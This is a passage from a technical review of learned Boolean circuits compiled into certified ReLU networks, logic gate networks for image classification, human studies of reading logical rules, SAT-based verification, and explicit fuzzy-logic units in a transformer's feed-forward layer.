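The prediction starts as 0 for every input. Each stage then corrects it as follows:

1. Mark each training example 1 if the current prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. These marks are the residual.
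2. Estimate each input's influence on the residual, and select up to K inputs with the largest estimates above a threshold. (The experiments set the threshold to 0.)
3. Group the examples by their values on the selected inputs, and label each group with its most common mark. Groups that are tied or empty become "don't care" rows, which Espresso may fill in either way.
4. Run Espresso on this table of at most 2^K rows to get a DNF.
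5. Combine the DNF with the current prediction by XOR.

The process stops when the prediction fits every training example, when no input has an estimate above the threshold, or after a set number of stages.

XOR suits this purpose because a correction of 1 flips the prediction and a correction of 0 leaves it unchanged. A correction equal to the residual on every input would therefore make every prediction correct. Boosting, an older family of methods that also learn in stages, usually adds up weighted votes, whereas combining the stages with XOR keeps the result a logical formula.

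### Two stages on a small table

Suppose the target is (x1 AND x2) XOR x3, all eight rows are known, and K is 2. In the first stage the residual is the target itself. The input x3 has the largest influence, and x1 and x2 tie for second. MACCHIATO breaks ties by taking the lower-numbered input, so it selects x1 and x3. Each row of the small table then covers two rows of the original, one for each value of x2.

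| x1 | x3 | Target when x2 = 0 | Target when x2 = 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | don't care |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | don't care |

Espresso starts with NOT x1 AND x3, the term for the only row labelled 1, and tries to drop literals. Dropping x3 would make the term true on the first row, which must be 0. Dropping NOT x1 adds only a "don't care" row, which is allowed, so the first correction is just x3.

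This prediction is wrong only when x1 and x2 are both 1, so the new residual is x1 AND x2. In this residual, x1 and x2 each have an influence of 1/2, and x3 has none. MACCHIATO selects x1 and x2, Espresso returns x1 AND x2, and the combined formula is x3 XOR (x1 AND x2), which is the target. A single stage with K = 3 would also have fitted the table, but as a DNF with three terms and seven literals.

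On larger tables, Espresso cycles through three operations. It expands terms by dropping literals, as long as no term becomes true on a row labelled 0. It removes redundant terms. It also adds literals to some terms so that the next expansion can drop different ones. The resulting DNF always agrees with the labelled rows, but it may not be the shortest.

### Compiling the formula into ReLU units

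The compiler replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU units, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios call a module. In the table below, s is the sum of a gate's inputs and r is the number of inputs.

| Gate | Module |
|---|---|
| NOT a | ReLU(1 − a) |
| AND | ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r) |
| OR | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
| XOR | ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …, using r units |

The second AND unit always outputs 0 when the inputs are bits, because s is never more than r. It is included only to give AND and OR the same layout. OR needs two units if they are in the same layer, because a single ReLU unit that outputs only 0 and 1 can compute at most one term.

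To compile (x1 AND x2) XOR x3 by hand, let A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and s = A + x3. The output is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

| x1 | x2 | x3 | A | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
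| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The exact-realisation theorem states that the compiled network gives the same output as the learned circuit on every Boolean input. If the circuit has B inputs, M stages and P terms in total, the network has five layers after the input, with 2B units for the literals, 2P for the ANDs, 2M for the ORs, M for the XOR counts and 1 for the output. The example above would take 6 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 17 units. Seven of them don't affect the output, because three compute negations that the formula never uses and four always output 0.

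A circuit can also be compiled without being learned first. In *Optimizing Neural Network Representations of Boolean Networks*, Russell, Gavier and colleagues (2025) turn an already specified circuit into a network of threshold units. The method they build on writes each small piece of the circuit as a polynomial, such as a + b − ab for OR, and gives each of a, b and ab its own hidden unit. If the next unit only tests whether the total is above 0, a + b gives the same result with one fewer unit and three fewer connections. Such simplifications removed up to 60% of the units and 70% of the connections without changing the function.

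### A certified network that fails BNR

MACCHIATO supplies each network with a certificate that lists the inputs selected at each stage, the formula learned there, and the units that implement each gate.

A network with a complete certificate can fail BNR, the test of whether each unit takes at most two values, because the certificate is modular and need not give each unit a meaning. For example, the module for x1 OR x2 is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its first unit can output 0, 1 or 2, but the module computes OR exactly.

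Li, Ghoukasian, Kratsios and colleagues base an argument on the low BNR of trained MLPs. The OR module weakens that argument, because a unit that takes three values can be part of an exact gate. The module does not show that the units of trained MLPs belong to such gates.

In a compiled network, only the OR and XOR layers can fail the test, because every unit for a literal or an AND takes at most two values. In the 17-unit example, the only unit that fails is ReLU(s), which reaches 2 when both stages output 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also give a version of OR that passes, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s)), but it needs an extra layer. Since XOR can be built from AND, OR and NOT, a compiler could make every unit two-valued by using more layers or units.

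### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. At (0.75, 0.75), for example, the AND module outputs 0.5, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios assign no logical meaning to such values.

The network matches the learned circuit perfectly, but this does not guarantee that the circuit is the true rule. The circuit may be wrong about rows that were missing from the data. In one of the experiments below, the certified networks were right on only 60.7% of test inputs.

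Further training can destroy the certificate. If gradient descent moves the bias of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from −1 to −0.9, the unit outputs 0.1 when one input is 1 and 1.1 when both are, so it no longer computes AND exactly. This matters because the circuit can already make predictions and the network adds no accuracy, but Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest that the network could serve as a starting point for gradient descent or as part of a larger trainable model. In a larger model, the certificate would still hold if the compiled weights stayed fixed and the module's inputs were still bits, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure either condition.

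### The accuracy theorem and its assumptions

A separate theorem limits how often the learned rule is wrong. Let T be the number of training examples, m the maximum number of stages and S a limit on the number of inputs that matter. Under the assumptions below, the share of all possible inputs on which the prediction is wrong is at most

C·√( m·(2^S + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ),

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is a permitted probability of failure. The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with S but only slowly with B, the total number of inputs. The theorem assumes that:

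- the training inputs are independent and uniformly random, and each stage uses a fresh batch of them;
- with high probability, every influence estimate is within some margin ε of the true value;
- the inputs that should be selected have influences far enough above the threshold, and above those of competing inputs, that errors of size ε cannot change the selection;
- at every stage, the residual depends only on the selected inputs, of which there are at most S, and S is at most K.

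The last assumption implies that the target depends on at most K inputs, because the first residual is the target itself. One stage is then enough in principle, and later stages only correct mistakes due to limited data. The theorem therefore does not cover the worked example above, where the target has three relevant inputs and K is 2. A more general version allows such targets, but it adds the error of the best possible rule on the selected inputs, which may be large.

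The bound is also loose. For 1,000 examples, 15 inputs, eight relevant inputs and a single stage, it is about 0.52, no better than guessing, even if C is 1 and δ is 0.05. In the experiment with 1,000 examples and 15 inputs, the actual error was 0.007.

The assumption about influence estimates is the hardest to meet in practice. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the estimates are reliable in an idealised setting where each example comes with a copy that has one random bit flipped. Ordinary data contain such pairs only by chance. With T random examples of B input bits each, the expected number of pairs that differ only in a given bit is about T²/2^(B+1), so each extra bit halves it. With 50 input bits, eight pairs per bit would take about 134 million examples. A researcher who could choose which examples to label could easily obtain these pairs.

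### Comparison with plain Espresso and trained MLPs

For each target function in the experiments, a program chose the relevant inputs at random and filled in their truth table with coin flips. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared MACCHIATO, with up to 20 stages, to a single run of Espresso on all the inputs and to ReLU MLPs trained by gradient descent. The MLPs had the same depth and layer widths as the compiled networks. The table gives average test accuracy over 20 runs.

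| Configuration | Inputs | Relevant inputs | K | Training examples | MACCHIATO | Plain Espresso | Trained MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 | 84.2% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 76.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
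| 7 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | no result | 100% |
| 11 | 21 | 10 | 8 | all 2,097,152 | 90.4% | no result | 100% |

MACCHIATO's best result is in configuration 8, the only one where K equals the number of relevant inputs. There were about 15 pairs for each input, enough to find all eight relevant inputs almost every time. The small table then has 256 rows, and 1,000 random examples leave about 2% of them empty. Guessing the outputs for those rows would give an error of about 1%, close to the 0.7% observed. The MLP, which has to learn which inputs matter, was wrong on 27.3% of test inputs.

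In configurations 1 to 5, both the MLP and plain Espresso beat MACCHIATO. Configuration 5 has the fewest pairs, just under one per input. In a random function, about half of the pairs for a relevant input have different labels, so on average only three of the eight relevant inputs would show any influence. Plain Espresso needs no pairs and predicted every test label correctly from the same 4,000 examples.

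Configurations 1 to 4 had more pairs, but K was two below the number of relevant inputs. A larger K would probably have helped. Irrelevant inputs always have an estimate of exactly 0 in the first stage, so too large a K does no harm there. In configuration 1, K = 8 would have left only about 1% of the small table empty, which suggests an accuracy near 99%. Ghoukasian and Kratsios do not report this test.

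The low K also explains why MACCHIATO fell short in configurations 10 and 11, where it had the complete truth table. Every Boolean function can be written in exactly one way as an XOR of ANDs of unnegated variables, possibly with a constant 1. Corrections with six inputs contain no AND of more than six variables, and XORing them together cannot create one. A random function of eight inputs lacks all nine of the possible longer ANDs with probability 1/512, so six-input corrections can almost never match it exactly.

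However, they could reach an accuracy of at least 99.2%, rather than 91.8%. Changing at most two of the 256 rows always removes the longer ANDs, and up to 28 corrections, one for each choice of six inputs, can then reproduce the rest. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from how MACCHIATO chooses its corrections and from the limit of 20 stages. These two configurations test only how well a method reproduces a table it has already seen, and the MLPs did so perfectly after one pass through the data.

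Selecting inputs by influence gave higher accuracy than selecting them at random in all 11 of Ghoukasian and Kratsios's configurations. Random selection lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 59.5% in configuration 3 and from 99.3% to 53.8% in configuration 8.

MACCHIATO's main advantage over plain Espresso is speed on larger tables. The next table gives average running times in seconds.

| Configuration | MACCHIATO | Plain Espresso | Trained MLP |
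|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 inputs) | 0.42 | 0.11 | 8.25 |
| 4 (20 inputs) | 1.79 | 66.9 | 31.0 |
| 5 (23 inputs) | 1.07 | 578 | 44.7 |
| 9 (20 inputs, more data) | 25.9 | 1,110 | 580 |
| 10 (20 inputs, complete table) | 831 | over three hours | 8.02 |

Some of plain Espresso's slowness may come from the software that Ghoukasian and Kratsios used to run it, which requires every row of the truth table. With 23 inputs, that is 8.4 million rows, of which only 4,000 have labels. A program that read only the labelled rows might be faster.

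The compiler can turn any DNF into a certified network, including one from plain Espresso, so the case for learning a circuit first does not depend on MACCHIATO. In the nine configurations where plain Espresso finished, it was more accurate than the MLP in six, equal in two and slightly worse in one. These targets favour logical methods because their labels have no noise and most of their inputs are often irrelevant. The MLPs also had no weight decay, a common way to discourage large weights, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios describe no search for better training settings. Even so, on these tasks a certified network would usually have been at least as accurate as the trained one.

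## Whether people can read the circuits these designs produce

A certificate, or a network made only of gates, lets a reader look up what any single part computes, but the reader may still not understand what the whole network does. How much this matters depends on the size of the circuit, the operations it may use, and what the reader wants from it.

### The same function at different lengths

The length of a rule means little unless we know which operations are allowed. For example, the parity of 20 bits has a DNF with 2^19 = 524,288 terms of 20 literals each, more than ten million literals in all. A chain of 19 XOR gates computes the same function, with each gate combining the result so far with the next bit, and both versions are fully explicit.

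Even the short parity circuit is easy to recognise only when all its gates are XOR. A trained network could also contain XNOR gates, which output the opposite of XOR. A reader would then have to count the XNOR gates, because the circuit computes parity if their number is even and the opposite of parity if it is odd.

The rule "at least 3 of 5" has the same problem on a smaller scale. As an AND of ORs (conjunctive normal form, or CNF), it needs ten clauses of three literals, because at least one of any three inputs must be 1. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) gives a CNF version with 13 clauses and 29 literals. That version must contain helper variables, since 11 of its literals are different and five inputs and their negations make only ten. With an "at least" operator, the rule needs only that operator and a list of the five inputs. For several simple rules of this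 kind, decision trees were the longest, followed by CNF, and formulas with richer operators were by far the shortest.

Richer operators make the formula shorter but each step harder to read, which is partly why Ghoukasian and Kratsios leave out majority gates.

### From six gates to 61 million

In 2025, researchers at Google trained a network of gates to serve as the rule of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. The rule that draws a checkerboard has six gates, one of them redundant, so a person can trace all of it by hand.

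Image classifiers are at the other extreme. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.40 million | 60.38% |
| 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| 61.0 million | 86.29% |

Reading the largest network at one gate per second, without a break, would take almost two years. This somewhat overstates the work, because the network applies the same small trees of seven gates at many positions in the image, and a reader could study each tree once. But the trees feed into one another through 23 levels of two-input gates. If a single output gate were written out as a formula, in which nothing can be reused, it could contain up to 2^23 (about 8.4 million) literals. Many gates just copy one of their inputs, so the actual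 number is lower, but the formula would still be too long to help a reader.

Accuracy depends on a network's design as well as its size. An older, randomly wired network needed 5.12 million gates to reach 62.14% accuracy, and the newer design beats that with 3.08 million. Still, more recent work gives researchers little reason to build small circuits, because one newer design, IALGN, keeps improving as it grows, while older designs level off or get worse. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* shows this by plotting accuracy against the number of gates for networks with 12,000 or 128,000 gates per layer.

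Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, studied width instead, the number of gate trees side by side. In the standard design, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped rising as they added trees. They compared the trees gate by gate, counting the truth-table rows on which gates in the same position differ. Two trees differed by an average of 3.05 rows when the first layer had 128 trees, and by 1.86 when it had 512.

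The measure ignores which inputs a tree reads, so two trees with identical gates can compute quite different things. Learning a few common patterns may therefore help a reader less than the similarity between trees suggests. The remedy also makes the circuits harder to read. Park and colleagues divide the trees into groups and add a router, itself made of gates, that picks one group for each input. Accuracy improved and the average difference rose to between 4.61 and 4.89 rows, but a reader now has more patterns to learn and must also understand the router.

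### Counting votes

A gate network for a Boolean function ends in one output gate, but the image classifiers end in a vote, which makes them harder to understand even when every gate is trivial to read.

*LILogic Net* (2025) describes networks with a single layer of 8,000 gates, each of which reads two input bits. They classify about 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with learned wiring and about 44% with fixed wiring. Each gate is easy to understand on its own, but the network picks the class whose gates output the most 1s, and each class has 800 gates if the ten classes share them equally.

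In a smaller vote with ten gates for class A and ten for class B, A beats B when more of A's gates are on than B's. This is equivalent to at least 11 of the 20 gates favoring A, where an A gate favors A when it is on and a B gate favors A when it is off. Written as a DNF over the gates' outputs, this rule requires 167,960 terms of 11 literals each.

The rule "A has more votes than B" is short, and a modest circuit can count the votes, but there is no short explanation for a particular answer. With 800 gates on each side, proving that A beats B requires citing 801 of the 1,600 outputs, unless the gates' shared inputs rule out some combinations.

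### What simplification removes

Some of the gates in a trained circuit are unnecessary, and a program can find many of them. Two gates are equivalent if no input makes their outputs differ. To check this, the program joins their outputs with an XOR and passes the result to a SAT solver, which tests whether a formula can ever be true. If the XOR can never be 1, the program can delete one gate and connect everything that used it to the other gate without changing the network's function.

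Kresse and colleagues ran this check on their CIFAR-10 networks, which started with 36,000 gates in three layers. They had already removed every gate whose output was unused. Each row of the table shows one training run.

| Layers with learned wiring | Test accuracy | Gates before the check | Gates after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% |
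| 3 | 55.6% | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% |

Learning the wires in more layers creates more duplicates, but the check removes them. All three networks end up with between 31,000 and 32,000 gates and are no easier to read than before.

A stronger simplifier would probably do better. This one merges only gates in the same layer, so it would not replace (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2) with a single XOR. It also treats the input bits as independent, although some depend on others. Each colour value in a pixel becomes ten bits, one per threshold, and a value above the eighth threshold is also above the third. On real images, "above the third AND above the eighth" is equivalent to "above the eighth", but the solver also allows impossible images in which the two differ.

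Kresse and colleagues also tried merging gates whose outputs were merely similar on the training images, which can change the function the network computes. The merging halved a network of 9,000 gates, and the result was about as accurate as a network trained with 4,500 gates from the start.

Li and colleagues report that the formulas decoded from the Stochastic Boolean Circuit are shorter than the originals it was meant to learn, averaging 9.80 tokens (occurrences of variables plus operators) against 11.80. But a program generated the originals without simplifying them, so they can be longer than necessary. For example, (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2) has eight tokens but is equivalent to x1. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading the difference as more than a bias toward simple forms. It may not show even that, since a decoded formula can also be short because it has lost part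 of the function.

### How well people read logical rules

Experiments on people have used written rules and specifications rather than trained circuits, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants read sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody could already know about. Each rule mapped an OR of ANDs of observations to an OR of ANDs of recommendations. The three tasks were to choose a recommendation that fit the rules, to check a given one, and to say whether changing one observation would change the verdict on a given recommendation.

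People took longer to use longer rule sets, but the kind of complexity mattered more than the length. Each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each additional intermediate concept, such as a named combination of observations that later rules relied on, added about six seconds. Repeating the same observation in more rules had no clear effect.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when they defined it once and then used its name. This suggests that circuits may be hard to read, because they reuse intermediate results to save space and every gate is a new concept. The study had at most five such concepts, though, and spelling out hundreds of them each time would make the rules impractically long.

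None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This offers only limited reassurance, because the participants had passed a test, were told to put accuracy before speed, and never saw more than ten lines of rules, not counting definitions. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a changed observation as for questions that asked participants to choose a recommendation.

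*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gave participants a harder task, and they did much worse. The 62 participants read specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to AND, OR and NOT. Each specification constrained the blue team's plans in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether the blue team would win with every plan that met the specification, would lose with some of them, or had no plan that could meet it.

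Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for blind guessing among three options. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and within this range, longer ones did not produce significantly more errors. Participants preferred specifications translated into indented English, but neither this format nor decision trees made a significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation for the errors.

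People tended to approve the specifications they read, a dangerous bias, and were wrong more than half the time when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

The question is hard partly because it covers every possible plan, so overlooking one exception makes the answer wrong. Siu and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier study, in which people with some training judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a specification. Those people did better, though they had only two options to choose from. Predicting a circuit's output for one input resembles this easier task, while looking for a hidden fault in the circuit is more like checking every possible plan.

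Researchers had seldom tested claims of readability this way. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, but none of the research teams had asked outsiders to interpret the results.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) documents some of the mistakes readers make. Participants thought aloud while predicting a system's decisions. Those given rules worked through them condition by condition, but some misremembered which attribute to test or what the threshold was. One compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. Those given weights often skipped the multiplication and estimated the result by eye.

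*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests separately whether people can predict a system's decisions and whether they can state its rule. Among people who received only correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Of these, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong one and two said they had seen no pattern. In another condition, where 85% of the explanations were correct, 17 people stated the right rule, but only eight of them reached 80% on prediction. A test of prediction alone can therefore overstate or understate what a reader has understood.

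### What programs can do with a circuit

People are worst at judging whether a property holds for every input, which a SAT solver can determine. On this view, explicit gates are useful even if nobody reads them.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested gate networks for fairness and robustness on data about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. To check fairness with respect to ethnicity, they write two copies of the network as one large formula, with inputs that differ only in ethnicity. A solver then looks for a pair of inputs on which the first copy is confident and the second picks a different class. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense for every possible input, including those not in the data.

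Confidence here is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. Kresse and colleagues search for the lowest confidence above which the guarantee holds, so the guarantee does not cover less confident decisions. On one set of income data, when they allowed large changes to the numerical features, it covered nothing because no input reached the required confidence.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The fairness search had a limit of eight hours. It succeeded for every network except those for German credit data with more than 100 gates per layer, most of which ran out of time. Each query took under ten seconds for one network of 900 gates.

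Voting also made verification harder for the solver. Enlarging the output layer made verification much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers made little difference. But enlarging the output layer also improved accuracy more, reaching 83.4% on the income data, compared with 82.6% from enlarging the earlier layers.

It is unclear how much easier it is to verify a logic-gate network than an ordinary one. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which a direct encoding of ordinary networks succeeded for only one of them, even with three days allowed. But they could not reproduce the running times of the method closest to theirs, so they left out a direct comparison. Their largest network is also about 68,000 times smaller than the 61-million-gate classifier.

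A program can also explain one decision at a time, which may be all a reader needs. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a classifier interpretable if every decision has a small explanation, however long the whole formula is. When a DNF returns 1, any true term explains why. To explain answers of 0 as well, they require both the function and its negation to have DNFs with short terms.

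Requiring a short explanation for every answer is a strict condition. For an OR of ten ANDs, each with its own two variables, two literals are enough to justify a 1, but justifying a 0 requires a false variable from each of the ten pairs. Parity of 20 bits needs all 20 literals for either answer, no matter how few gates compute it. Cooper and colleagues find that nested k-DNFs, a new family of formulas, are a promising alternative to decision trees of limited depth. Their definition assumes that short explanations are easy to understand, which the experience of Siu's participants puts in some doubt.

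Automated explanation of gate networks is less developed than verification. In their work on wiring, Kresse and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect an answer, but doubt whether it extends beyond handwritten digits. A language model might describe a small circuit in plain English. If someone translated that description into a formula, a solver could check exactly whether it matches the circuit. Doing the same for an MLP would first require encoding its weighted sums exactly.

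### Formulas over pixels

A short formula doesn't help a reader if its variables mean nothing to them. On tabular data, a literal can be a readable condition such as "age above 36". The CIFAR-10 networks of Kresse and colleagues take 30,720 input bits, ten for each of three colours in each of 1,024 pixels. A gate in the first layer might compute "the red value in row 5, column 12 is above the third threshold, AND the blue value in row 20, column 7 is not above the sixth". A reader can tell exactly what this gate computes, but not what it has to do with cats or trucks.

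A circuit is a little easier to read when its inputs stand for recognizable features. The larger networks of Petersen and colleagues begin with fixed detectors for edges and curves, so an input bit can record an edge at a certain place. But nothing in the training makes any later gate represent something as complex as a wheel.

Verification has the same limit. The fairness check was possible because ethnicity was one of the inputs. For an image network, a solver could prove that changing three pixels never alters a certain answer, but it could not prove that the network recognises every truck, because nobody has a formula over pixels that defines a truck.

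One way around this is to apply the logic to concepts instead of pixels. Park and colleagues cite LogicCBM, which uses trainable logic operations to combine the concepts in a concept-based model. A rule such as "has wings AND NOT has feathers" would be easy to read, but an image classifier must first detect whether the picture shows wings. If an ordinary neural network does that, its weights are as opaque as before.

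## Explicit logic inside a language model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several hundred real numbers, not as bits, so any logic inside it has to work on truth values that the network derives from those numbers.

A transformer processes these lists in layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then the feed-forward layer, an MLP with one hidden layer, works on each token separately. The transformer adds the MLP's output to the token's list. In the models below, each list has 768 numbers, and an ordinary feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units that use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

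In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) assigned a quarter of the feed-forward layer's weights to units that compute AND and AND NOT.

### Soft AND and soft AND NOT

Each pair of logic units shares two operands, A and B. Each operand is a weighted sum of the token's 768 numbers, passed through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Oskin treats this value as a degree of membership, as in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. One unit outputs A·B ("A and B") and the other outputs A·(1 − B) ("A and not B").

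Suppose the two weighted sums for a token are 2 and −1. The sigmoid gives A = 0.88 and B = 0.27, so A·B is 0.24 and A·(1 − B) is 0.64, which means "A and not B" is mostly true for this token.

The two outputs always sum to A. If B is 0.5 for every token, each output is half of A, and the pair is an ordinary soft threshold that performs no logic.

The formula for AND is the same as in the smooth gates of Petersen and colleagues, but here the values are not rounded to bits after training. The design makes the operation explicit, but its operands are weighted sums that are as hard to read as any others.

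Oskin's main model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each feed-forward layer contains 2,304 GELU units and 384 operand pairs, which together use as many weights as the baseline's 3,072 GELU units. The output weights of the logic units start at zero, so these units affect the model's output only if training changes those weights.

### A separate test on parity

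Oskin first compared several kinds of unit on parity, using small feed-forward networks without attention. The table gives the largest number of bits at which each kind reached at least 75% accuracy.

| Hidden units | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| A·B only | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A·B and A·(1 − B) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Products without the sigmoid | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

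The logic units do best in a single layer, and their lead mostly disappears in deeper networks. The counting pattern described earlier computes ten-bit parity with ten ReLU units, and even the narrowest GELU networks in this test had 16 hidden units. Oskin is therefore wrong to attribute the lead to ordinary networks needing exponentially many units. The test measures what training finds rather than what the units can represent. Its pass mark is also lenient, since guessing scores 50% and a network that has learned parity scores 100%.

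### Results on text

The next table compares the language model with its baseline after one and two passes through the data. A perplexity of 19 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

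| Measure | Baseline, one pass | With logic, one pass | Baseline, two passes | With logic, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.00 | 19.11 | 18.32 | 18.36 |
| LAMBADA | 25.4% | 26.2% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| BLiMP | 80.7% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 79.0% |

The models have nearly the same perplexity, but the logic model is worse at grammar and falls further behind in the second pass. Some of the largest gaps are on quantifiers and on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question nearby, so an explicit NOT evidently did not help with the grammar of negation.

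Oskin's explanation is that an operand pair provides one independent feature, A, and one product, while two GELU units with the same number of weights provide two independent features. Independent features seem to matter more than products for predicting text.

### How much logic survives training

Oskin concludes that genuine two-operand logic is concentrated in the first layer and declines during training. After one pass, the average of A·B is 0.134 in the first layer and between 0.013 and 0.040 in the others. The first-layer average fell from 0.195 early in training to 0.087 after the second pass.

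These averages are weak evidence. In every layer with published figures, the average of A·B is nearly equal to the average of A times the average of B, which is 0.286 × 0.484 = 0.138 in the first layer. In later layers, B still averages about 0.5, and only A is much lower. The averages would look the same whether B were stuck at 0.5 or were an informative bit, independent of A and on half the time. The average of A·B may fall just because A is on less often.

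A better measure is how much B varies while A is on. Of the 257 active pairs in the first layer, 221 scored below 0.02 and only eight scored 0.1 or more. A middle layer had five active pairs, all below 0.02. The conclusion about the first layer still holds, but even that layer contains little crisp logic. By a stricter test, Oskin found fewer than ten true two-operand units in the whole model.

Disabling all the logic units in the first layer raised perplexity by about 187, compared with 1 to 6 for any other layer. This shows that the model depends on those units, but most of them act as soft thresholds, so it doesn't show that the model depends on their logic.

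One of the few readable pairs has an operand A that responds to very common tokens, such as commas and "the". The pair's AND output keeps those tokens, while its AND NOT output picks out content words such as "Nintendo". Removing this pair changes almost nothing. In the first layer's whole output, however, removing the direction that carries the same distinction does 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, so many units must share the feature.

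The logic does not always fade. When Oskin trained similar units on parity, the share computing two-operand logic rose from 0.6% to 47.5% as the networks learned the task, averaged over 15 runs. The design evidently allows logic to form, but training on text prediction does little to preserve it.

### When the whole layer is logic

Oskin also varied the share of the feed-forward layer given to logic. A full pass takes about 273,000 training steps.

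| Share of logic | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% | completed the pass |
| 50% | completed the pass, with perplexity 21.6 |
| 75% | diverged at about 136,000 steps |
| 90% | diverged at about 24,000 steps |
| 95% | diverged at about 32,000 steps |
| 100% | diverged at about 16,000 steps |

Oskin suspects that the all-logic model fails because of vanishing products, which also hamper networks of AND and OR rules. Adding a linear path around the layer delayed the failure to step 69,000, and holding the size of the layer's output constant delayed it to step 19,000, but neither change prevented it.

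However, the test for divergence may have been too strict. Oskin stopped a run if its perplexity exceeded 100 at any moment after step 15,000, and the all-logic run failed almost as soon as this rule took effect. A month later, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) reported that healthy runs with such units also occasionally exceed 100. Several runs first recorded as failures trained normally under a looser rule, though it is unclear whether these included any of the runs in the table. In that paper, an all-logic feed-forward layer did train when an extra penalty pushed its operands toward 0 or 1, but it diverged when a second penalty also pushed them toward 0.

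### Units with a short memory

A·B can combine only features of the current token's list. Oskin therefore added units that remember whether a feature occurred recently. Each has a membership value M for the current token, computed like A and B, and one type of memory follows the rule

new memory = the larger of M and γ × old memory,

where γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the memory would never fade, like the statement "this feature has occurred somewhere earlier". A second type keeps a running average instead, which approximates how often the feature has occurred.

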